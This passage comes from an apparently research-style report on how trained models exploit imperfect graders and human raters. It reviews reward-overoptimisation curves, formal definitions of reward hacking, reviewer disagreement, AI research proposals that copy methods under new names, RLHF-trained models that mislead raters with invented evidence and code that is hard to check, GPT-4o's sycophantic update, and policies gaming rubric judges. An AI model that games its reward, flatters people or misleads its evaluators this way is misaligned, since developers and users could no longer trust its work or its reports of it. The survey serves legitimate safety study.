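| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
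| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these coefficients, 16 samples already achieve 90% of the best possible gain. Going from the optimum of 147 samples to 60,000 takes 400 times as much computing and loses a third of that gain. Losing all of it would take about 24 million samples, so with best-of-n, quality falls slowly past the optimum. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, which are also made up, reinforcement learning would reach its highest gain, 1.36, at a divergence of 7.4 and lose the whole gain at a divergence of about 55. The divergence can keep growing for as long as training continues, without any more computing per answer.

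Gao and colleagues also tested their best-of-n formula on new results, since it is easy to fit a curve to existing data. They chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 and found that the formula still fit.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so quality peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, and reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat guessing. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but training four times on the same ones brought no benefit. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller policy's.

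Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so a divergence that is safe for one method cannot be assumed safe for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score instead of divergence, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because selection for lucky errors can't explain it. When errors are independent and normally distributed, expected quality always rises with the score. In one of their examples, the question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers according to a small reward model was "A sponge", and the best of 100 was about a tornado being a swirling cloud of air. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 between the two, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results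 for single questions are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

The same rise and fall happens when people do the judging. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020) trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, optimising some much harder than others against the same reward model. Human raters then compared the summaries with reference summaries from the dataset. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but more made them worse, until raters least liked the ones that the reward model scored highest. The experiment had too few human ratings to fit a precise curve, but it shows that the decline does not depend on using a model as the judge.

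Gao and colleagues also saw similar-looking curves on WebGPT's question-answering task, which is closer to research. They warned against extrapolating to models that can deliberately manipulate a grader, because their own models were too weak to do so.

### Accurate graders that train worse policies

CycleReviewer was accurate on human papers but still overrated CycleResearcher's. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar problem in creative writing, which also has no answer key. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model to predict which of two Reddit stories got more votes, and it was right 79% of the time. They then trained smaller judges to imitate the gold model, and used those judges' verdicts to train policies to write stories.

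Training raised the agreement between one judge, a four-billion-parameter model that reasoned before giving its verdict, and the gold model on human stories from 60.0% to 83.2%. The policy that learned from the trained judge peaked at an Elo rating of 803, as measured by the gold model, then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the policy at its peak would win about 85% of comparisons with its step-460 version. The policy that learned from the untrained judge had a rating of 542 at the same step.

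The trained judge's policy still had a much better peak, so a developer who knew when to stop would choose the trained judge. One who always trained for 460 steps would do slightly better with the untrained judge.

Judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first were less accurate on human stories at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policies they produced had a higher peak. Raychev and colleagues used a different training method for each kind of judge, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference. A limited follow-up with another model as the standard was inconclusive.

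### What more comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons help, but they found no neat formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model of training, they prove that the average gain in quality over the starting policy can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

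Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality among possible outputs, $K$ is the limit on KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the probability that a given output is a suitable answer to the prompt. $p$ represents how far comparisons made for one task carry over to others, and $p = 1$ means they carry over completely.

The bound combines two separate limits, and the lower one applies. The first comes from the divergence. Optimisation can only make outputs more likely than they were, and a divergence of $K$ is roughly enough to pick the best of $e^K$ random outputs. The best of that many draws from a normal distribution is about $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ above the mean. To prove this properly, Aouad and colleagues use a standard inequality from information theory, which implies that for every positive number $t$

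$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$. Both terms then equal $\sigma\sqrt{K/2}$, and they add up to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The second limit comes from the data. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different outputs. In this model the comparisons give no information about any other output, so an output outside the set is average in expectation. At best, a method can find the best of the compared outputs that suit the prompt, and there are at most $2pM$ of these on average. The expected maximum of $N$ normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. Adding 1 to $N$ allows for choosing an average output instead.

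The table shows this second limit for three datasets. The smallest is slightly larger than Sun and colleagues' set of 248 corrections, the middle one is about the size of the dataset used to train WebGPT's reward model, and the largest has as many pairs as Tong and colleagues' citation data.

| Comparisons | $\log(1+2M)$ | Cap if $p = 1$ | Cap if $p = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6.4 | 3.6σ | 2.0σ |
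| 16,000 | 10.4 | 4.6σ | 3.4σ |
| 720,341 | 14.2 | 5.3σ | 4.4σ |

With $p = 1$, the largest dataset has 2,400 times as many comparisons as the smallest, but its cap is only about 50% higher. Raising the cap by one more σ would take over 300 times as much data as the largest dataset has. The second column also gives the largest divergence worth allowing. With 300 comparisons, a divergence above 6.4 (about what picking the best of 1,600 samples produces) can't raise the cap any further.

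This table makes a small dataset look surprisingly good because the cap is generous. Aouad and colleagues also describe a method that comes close to the cap when the dataset is very large. It takes about $\sqrt{2M}$ outputs and compares every pair. With M = 300 comparisons, it ranks 24 outputs, and the best of 24 is only about 1.9σ above average.

The cap levels off, whereas Gao and colleagues' curves eventually fall. This is because the cap assumes the best possible use of the comparisons, and an ideal grader would give an average score to any output it had no information about. Real reward models give such outputs confident scores, some of them far too high.

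The proof needs strong assumptions. Quality must be normally distributed and independent across outputs. Pairs must be chosen without any knowledge of quality, an assumption Tong and colleagues broke by picking papers with a clear difference in citations. Comparing two outputs must also give no information about a third. This last assumption is the least realistic, because a reward model is useful only when it can generalise to new outputs. A real grader could therefore exceed the cap, so 3.6σ and 5.3σ are better read as a guide to how slowly the benefits of data grow than as actual ceilings.

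The formula fit the experiments surprisingly well. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each reward model, they tried best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score. For the smallest reward model, a formula based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for one based on $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for one based on $M$. With realistic noise that changed a third of the labels, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ formula still explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation, even though the gold scores didn't follow a normal distribution.

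The exact shape is still uncertain, however. A formula based on $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest model, and fit very slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy. The two curves are nearly the same between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each fit also had two adjustable numbers and only ten data points, so it tested how the gain grows with data, not whether it stays within the cap. Aouad and colleagues selected among or reweighted the outputs of a fixed policy rather than training one. The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is strong, at least in this setting, but the evidence for the square root is weaker.

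### Whether any imperfect grader is safe

A grader could perhaps be incomplete without ever steering training in the wrong direction. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) works out when this is possible. It calls a proxy hackable if there are two policies where the first scores higher on the proxy but the second scores higher on the true reward. If a proxy is unhackable, a change in policy that raises the proxy score can never lower true quality.

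"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is also incomplete, but it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. It therefore seems safe for a proxy to leave out a minor detail.

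That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans the attic and bedroom 60% of the time and otherwise does nothing has an average proxy score of 1.2 and an average true score of 1.2. A policy that always cleans the attic and kitchen has a proxy score of 1 and a true score of 2, so the worse policy scores higher on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if every randomised policy is allowed, a proxy can be hacked, meaning that some change of policy raises the proxy but lowers the true reward, unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them is the same for every policy. The idea is to mix a policy that is best by both measures with one that is worst by both, in varying proportions. Any other policy scores the same as one of these mixtures on the proxy, and the same as one of them, possibly a different one, on the true reward. If the two mixtures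 differ, a mixture between them will score better than that policy on one measure and worse on the other. An unhackable proxy must therefore give the same mixture as the true reward for every policy, which means that the two rankings are identical.

This theorem is a problem for graders of research because language models choose their words at random. It still holds if we consider only policies with close to the highest possible proxy score. But if the possible policies form a finite list, some useful unhackable proxy always exists.

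Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is very strict. A proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, however small the difference and even if training would never reach either policy. A hackable proxy may therefore never be hacked in practice.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less demanding test, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states formally. A proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, but the policy that maximises it is worse than the starting policy. This is closer to what a developer worries about. In the best-of-n illustration above, quality at 60,000 samples is past its peak but still well above its starting level, and it would fall below that level only beyond 24 million samples.

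### Errors that more labels leave in place

Both Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues treat a model's scores as the truth, or "gold" scores. In a real training run, the expert's rating would replace the gold score. Their curves therefore show how $e$, the rating, changes as training raises $s$, the grader's score. They measure the effects of grader error, but not $q$, the quality of the work. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study, since raters may choose answers that only appear to be what they want.

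The sponge riddle shows that the gold model, whose scores such an experiment treats as the truth, can itself be wrong. With 30,000 samples, the small reward model selected an answer about a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored this answer 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it had given to "A sponge", so it counted as an improvement in the experiment.

The formula for selection shows how much rater error can matter. Suppose quality, rater error and grader error are independent, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. A plan that scores 3 points above average then has an expected quality $3 \times 1/2 = 1.5$ points above average. Its expected rating from experts is $3 \times 1.5/2 = 2.25$ points above average, so a check against experts would reveal only half of the 1.5-point overestimate.

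Now suppose the developer collects so many ratings that the grader predicts the experts perfectly. A plan that scores 3 points above average has an expected quality of $3 \times 1/1.5 = 2$ points above average. The experts would also score it 3 points above average, so collecting more of their ratings would not reduce the remaining 1-point error.

Systematic rater errors are more harmful than independent ones. If experts consistently prefer something that makes research worse, such as bold claims, a grader that predicted their opinions perfectly would train the policy to produce more of it, and quality could fall while the ratings kept rising. Something similar has already happened in summarisation, a simpler task. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes an earlier project on training language models with human feedback, in which the raters thought highly of the model's summaries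 but the researchers thought them fairly poor. The team responded by training its raters more carefully and checking their judgements against its own. The researchers could do this because they could read a Reddit post and judge for themselves what a good summary would be.

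## What human experts miss when they rate research

Rater error is hard to measure in research because checking an expert's verdict on a research plan, unlike a verdict on a summary, may take months of experiments. Disagreement between experts is the easiest part of that error to measure.

### How far reviewers agree

In 2014, NeurIPS sent 166 submissions to two separate committees. *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2024) gives their decisions:

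| | Committee 2 accepted | Committee 2 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 1 accepted | 22 | 21 |
| Committee 1 rejected | 22 | 101 |

When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time. The committees disagreed on 25.9% of the papers both reviewed. NeurIPS (2021) calculated that two committees each accepting a quarter of the papers at random would disagree on 37.5%, so the observed agreement corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.3.

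NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of them, and that about half the accepted papers would change if the conference reviewed everything again. *The Review Lottery* (2026) finds similar noise at ICLR. It simulates pairs of committees from ordinary ICLR reviews, and with three reviewers per paper it gets the same rate of disagreement as the 2021 experiment.

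More recent figures cover individual reviewers. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) uses reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences between 2017 and 2025. Two independent reviewers put a pair of papers in the same order 61.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the correlation $\rho$ between two reviewers' scores follows from

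$$0.61 = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

which gives $\rho \approx 0.34$. A single reviewer would then side with the consensus of a very large panel about 70% of the time.

Committees do better than individuals because averaging cancels some of the random error. The average scores of the two 2014 committees correlated at 0.55, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026). Under the same assumption of normal scores, a correlation of 0.55 implies that each committee would accept 51% of the other's choices, which is almost exactly what happened. The calculation also shows what to expect from stricter selection:

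| Share of papers the first panel picks | Share of its picks that the second panel would also pick |
|---|---|
| 25% | 51% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 1% | 16% |

The second panel always agrees with the first more often than it would by chance. Still, if a research agent writes 100 plans and an expert panel picks the best, there is only about a one-in-six chance that an equally good panel would put that plan in its own top 1%. *Change the Funnel* likewise finds that chance plays a larger role in a conference's decisions when its acceptance rate is lower.

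This kind of disagreement does limited harm to training because random errors cancel out over many ratings. Aouad and colleagues' reward models improved steadily with more data even when noise had changed a third of the labels. But errors that most experts share don't cancel out, and measuring agreement can't reveal them, because a shared bias makes reviewers agree more.

A 1982 experiment offers limited evidence that reviewers share an error, which is judging work by its authors' prestige. As *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) recounts, Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published psychology articles to the journals that had printed them, replacing the authors' prestigious affiliations with invented low-status ones. Three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. Of the nine articles that went on to review, the journals rejected eight, mostly for "serious methodological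 flaws". But Peters and Ceci had no comparison group of articles that kept their original affiliations, and a selective journal rejects most of what it receives, so inconsistent reviewing could explain much of the result.

Experts can only be wrong about the parts of a rating that have a right answer. NeurIPS's *How do Authors’ Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors’ Perceptions* found that even people who wrote a paper together disagree about its quality, and suggests that judging papers may be a task "with no objectively right answer". That may well be true of how exciting a result is, but an expert who says that a method will work, or that nobody has tried it before, can be plainly wrong.

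### Ideas before and after someone tries them

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested experts' predictions about research ideas by having people carry out the ideas. These came from the same team's earlier study, in which 49 researchers and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed projects in natural language processing. Expert reviewers in that study rated the AI's ideas higher than the humans'.

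For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea. Humans had written 19 of the ideas and the AI 24. The team assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics and didn't reveal where they came from. The researchers had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and handed in their code and a four-page paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, also blind to the source, wrote 181 reviews, four or five per project.

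| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the human ideas barely changed, except for a modest fall in the overall score. The AI ideas lost between 1.0 and 2.0 points on every measure, significantly more than the human ideas in each case.

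The study shows that experts had overrated the AI's ideas relative to the humans', but it doesn't establish that the AI's ideas were worse. After execution, they scored lower on all four measures, though none of these differences is statistically significant when each idea counts as one data point. Several become significant if all 181 reviews count separately, but counting them this way overstates the evidence because reviews of the same project aren't independent.

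A reward model that perfectly predicted the first set of ratings would reproduce this mistake. It would score the AI's ideas 1.17 points above the humans' for effectiveness, but once people had run the experiments, the humans' ideas scored 0.66 points higher.

The ratings also did a poor job of picking out the better ideas within each group. These are the correlations between an idea's scores before and after execution:

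| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ideas | −0.02 | −0.32 | 0.17 | −0.09 |
| Human ideas | −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

We shouldn't expect these correlations to be close to 1, since even two committees that read the same finished papers agreed with a correlation of only 0.55. The estimates are also rough because there were so few ideas. For the overall score of the AI ideas, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.48 to 0.33, so the early ratings probably predicted worse than a second committee would have. For the human ideas, the range extends up to 0.57, so the ratings may have been reasonably informative.

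Reviewers' comments suggest why the scores fell. Before execution, they often assumed that the method would work and asked how interesting it would be if it did. One wrote that the outcome was hard to predict, but that a successful project would deserve acceptance at any conference. After execution, reviewers could see the results and complained about small improvements over simple methods, missing comparisons and high computing costs. Hardly anyone had raised such problems when reading the proposals.

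Some proposals had also included plans that proved impractical. One AI idea got high marks for excitement partly because the plan was to recruit native speakers of several languages to judge a model's answers. The researcher who carried it out replaced them with a language model to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers made this kind of substitution in six of the AI's ideas and none of the humans', but leaving those six out doesn't change the conclusions.

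Another possible explanation is that people worked less hard on the AI's ideas, spending 94 hours on average, compared with 113 for the human ideas. However, reviewers gave both groups' code the same average mark and judged that both had followed the original proposals about equally well. Si and colleagues also used different reviewers before and after execution, which could shift all the scores but wouldn't explain why those of the AI ideas fell so much more.

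A more serious limit is that all the ideas were about new ways of prompting language models, which need few resources to test, and that the AI ideas came from a model released in 2024. Current models may be better at proposing ideas that work, at making ideas sound as if they will work, or both. We can't tell from the study which ability has improved faster. The experts who preferred the plans from Goel and colleagues' trained model to those from the untrained one also didn't see any of the plans carried out.

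### Copied ideas that looked new

The novelty scores of the AI ideas fell by about a point, even though a disappointing result doesn't make an idea less new. A full paper may make an idea's overlap with earlier work easier to see. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) provides more direct evidence that experts overrate the novelty of AI proposals.

Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 researchers in natural language processing to assume that AI-written documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources. Of the 50 documents, 36 were new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with Si and colleagues' published code, four were example proposals that Si and colleagues had released, and ten were papers by the AI Scientist. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A 4 meant a large part of the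 method came from two or three earlier papers without credit.

Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the alleged sources' authors and adjusted the scores according to their replies. Afterwards, 12 of the 50 documents (24%) had a score of 4 or 5. Including cases where they couldn't reach the authors would raise this to 36%.

One of the documents that scored 5 was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", an example proposal from Si and colleagues' earlier study. Its method matches, step by step, one in a 2023 paper on measuring a language model's uncertainty, but it uses different terms. The paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", for instance, becomes a "resonance graph". The researchers who wrote the 2023 paper confirmed the match. Expert reviewers in the earlier study had read the proposal and missed the match.

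Those reviewers may have been just as knowledgeable, but they were asked to score novelty, excitement and feasibility. An expert who isn't looking for a source will notice it only if they happen to remember it. Rater error therefore depends on what we ask experts to do as well as on how much they know. The renaming makes the source harder to spot, because even someone who knows the 2023 paper well may not recognise a "resonance graph".

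The study has no human-written proposals for comparison, so it can't show that AI systems copy more than people do. Telling experts to assume plagiarism may also have made them too ready to find it. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the supposed source lowered the score by at least two points. But the verified figure already includes those corrections, and the experts probably also missed some sources because they had limited time to search.

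Gupta and Pruthi's description of how the code generates proposals suggests another reason for the fall in Si and colleagues' scores. In the original version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes about 4,000 short ideas per topic, and removing near-duplicates leaves about 200. The system expands these into full proposals and compares them in pairs over five rounds. The AI ideas, unlike the human ideas, had therefore already been through a selection similar to best-of-n, by a judge that saw only text. This selection may have favoured proposals that read better than they work, though neither team tested that.

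An agent trained on experts' novelty scores could score as well by describing a known method in unfamiliar words as by inventing a new one, and describing a known method would be much easier. Nobody has yet shown that training increases this kind of copying. The model that wrote the proposals in this study was not trained on such scores.

### Training on approval

The experts in these studies judged work by systems that hadn't trained on their ratings. Training on those ratings could make rater error worse by teaching a policy which mistakes its raters tend to make.

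Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used two tasks with known answers, which let them measure quality, human rating and the grader's score separately. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

Each training run for the reading task used one of two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general chatbot preferences. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated the human raters, who in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

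Once the model had been trained, people judged outputs for 250 questions from each task without knowing whether they came from the original or the trained model. For the reading task, the team hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per question. For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it. Everyone earned more for correct judgements.

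| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after training | All judgements that were wrong, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

False approvals rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading experiment and by 18.3 points in programming, while the models' answers became hardly more accurate. Raters in that reading experiment ended up wrong on 58.5% of two-choice questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

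The raters were still careful. They used the full three minutes for the reading questions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the outputs had changed. The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the raters' tests. In one example, its program passed every test the raters tried but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

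When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often and got better at the tasks. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### How realistic the experiment was

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found serious problems. In the reading task, the reward model never saw the passage, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded convincing. The policy saw only the first few hundred words of the passage, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of these shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The policy therefore mostly couldn't learn to be right, and could earn more reward only by making its guesses more persuasive.

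Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

They also tried the newer model and prompts with the passages still cut off. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The decline in the original experiment may therefore have depended on the model or the prompts as well as the missing text.

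This replication covered one of the three experiments and involved no human raters. The loss of text was less drastic in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off. The students' mistakes in that task still need an explanation. Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was deliberate, because real raters often have no time to check a long document.

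A developer who accidentally hid the passage from both models would fix it as a bug, so the experiment is poor evidence about how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. It is better evidence about what happens when a policy can't find the right answer and its grader can't recognise one. Research agents are sometimes in that position. CycleResearcher, for example, wrote papers without running experiments, and CycleReviewer had no data to check them against. Supplying the missing information in such cases would mean running the study.

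### A sycophantic update to ChatGPT

A similar problem appeared in ChatGPT in late April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

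OpenAI reported that its standard evaluations of the update looked good and that users who tried it in a limited test seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The ratings accurately reflected that people liked the answers, so a better model of users' preferences wouldn't have prevented the problem.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* accepts that production models have learned to mislead people, but attributes this to training on feedback from users, which it distinguishes from hired annotators' judgements. The distinction matters because users often rate a reply to their own question or a comment on their own work, and may enjoy agreement for its own sake. An annotator reading a stranger's conversation has less reason to enjoy the model's agreement.

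### Experts judging research

The ideation-execution study and the plagiarism study need the least adjustment, because researchers were judging research in both. The reasons for their mistakes also seem to apply in other fields. A chemist who reads a proposal has to guess whether the reaction will work, just as Si and colleagues' reviewers had to guess whether a prompt would. Nobody can remember every paper in a large field. But the size of the error could be quite different elsewhere. Experts who have seen hundreds of similar experiments succeed or fail, as in some branches of engineering, may predict the results much better.

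It is less clear how far Wen and colleagues' result applies to experts. Their raters had three minutes per question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people about 15 minutes to read. Si and colleagues' reviewers knew the subject and spent an average of 52 minutes on a four-page paper with its code. They should catch many of the tricks that worked on hurried readers, such as invented statistics or an argument that doesn't follow.

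But the extra time helps only with what a reviewer can check by reading. Those 52 minutes were less than 1% of the time the researchers had spent on the experiments, so a reviewer could repeat at most a tiny part of the work. The programming students were in a similar position. They had relevant training and could run the code, but they still accepted more wrong programs from the trained model. This suggests that expertise gives limited protection when raters can only make simple checks and a policy can learn which ones they tend to use.

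Flattery is probably a smaller problem with blind review, where an agent doesn't know who will read its paper or what they believe. It would be a bigger problem if developers trained agents on the reactions of the scientists they assist, which is the kind of data ScienceBuddy is meant to collect. Suppose a biologist proposes that a certain protein drives a disease, and the agent can either design an experiment that might refute the idea or find three more papers that support it. The biologist may thank the agent for the papers but argue about the experiment. Training on those reactions would teach the agent to look for supporting papers, even though the experiment would be better science.

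No published study seems to have directly tested whether training a research agent on experts' ratings makes those experts worse at judging its work. A convincing test would need experts to rate the agent's plans from before and after training, and other researchers to carry out both sets of plans to check the ratings. Si and colleagues' 43 projects took about 4,400 hours of work, and this test would need about as many projects for each version of the agent.

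## How trained models exploit automated graders and reviewers

Grader error is easier to measure than rater error, because a developer can compare one grader with a better one without running any experiments. Developers usually score the policy's outputs at several points in training with both the training grader and a stronger or independent one, then check whether the two scores diverge, as they did for the research plans in Goel et al.

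Several teams studied this separation in more detail in 2026, mostly by training models to answer medical or scientific questions. These answers are shorter than research plans, but a language model grades both by checking them against a rubric.

### Counting false credits

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5 on medical and science questions. They ran the training twice in each field, once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same answers for evaluation only. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong grader agreed on 92% in both fields.

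With the weak grader, the training score rose sharply in both fields, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. To see what the policy was learning at each stage, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit. Every 25 training steps, they calculated the share of these criteria that all three panel judges rejected. For example, if the grader newly credits 20 equally weighted criteria and all three judges reject eight of them, the share is 40%.

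| Field and training grader | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak grader | 39% at first, 65% at the end |
| Science, weak grader | 63% at first, 75% at the end |
| Medicine, strong grader | 15–21% throughout |
| Science, strong grader | 19–28% throughout |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, nearly two thirds of the policy's new gains were false. The true share may be higher, because a gain counted as false only if no judge on the panel accepted the criterion. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

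HealthBench, a public set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, provided a separate check. The policy trained with the weak grader scored best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with the strong grader was still improving when training stopped.

The team then had GPT-5.4 explain 53,447 false credits and grouped the explanations. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the grader assumed something that the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted something that was vaguer than the criterion required or only related to it. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions, so a better grader seems to make the same kinds of mistake less often.

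Mahmoud and colleagues also tested Qwen3-30B as a possible grader. It agreed with the panel on only 62% of medical criteria and 68% of science criteria, and when it was wrong, it was nearly always too lenient. Goel and colleagues trained against a grader from the same model family, so the divergence in their run is less surprising, although their stricter instructions may have made their grader more accurate.

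Having a panel of three leading models check every criterion is expensive, and Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper measure that uses only the policy itself. They let the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being shown them. Across the four main runs, the amount by which the gap shrank correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, even though the grader's score was still rising.

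### Training against a known bias

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly which of a grader's preferences the policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

$$J = r + B + \varepsilon$$

Here $r$ is the quality of the answer, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Noise tends to cancel over many answers, but a policy can raise its average score by increasing either $r$ or $B$.

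Nobody can observe $r$ and $B$ separately in a real judge, so Wang and colleagues added a bias of their own. One judge scored each answer against its rubric, and another added 0.5 if the answer had a particular irrelevant feature. The four features were certain words, good wishes to the reader, a particular layout, and praise of the answer itself. They then trained Qwen3-4B on the combined score.

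A bonus this large can easily outweigh quality. Suppose four answers score 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on the rubric, and the worst one contains self-praise. The bonus raises its total to 0.8, and GRPO gives it an advantage of 1.52, compared with 0.17 for the answer that scored 0.6.

In six of the eight runs, the total kept rising while the rubric score fell or stalled. The team dated the start of the exploitation to the step at which the gap between the two scores and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature had both passed set thresholds.

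| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Start of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | Good wishes | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Medical answers | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Medical answers | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Following instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Following instructions | Layout | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

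An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones early in training, and a ratio below 1 means the opposite. In both tasks, the policy took longer to exploit features that were more typical of bad answers. This makes sense because training that rewards good answers also makes the features that usually accompany them more common. But six runs are too few to establish a general rule.

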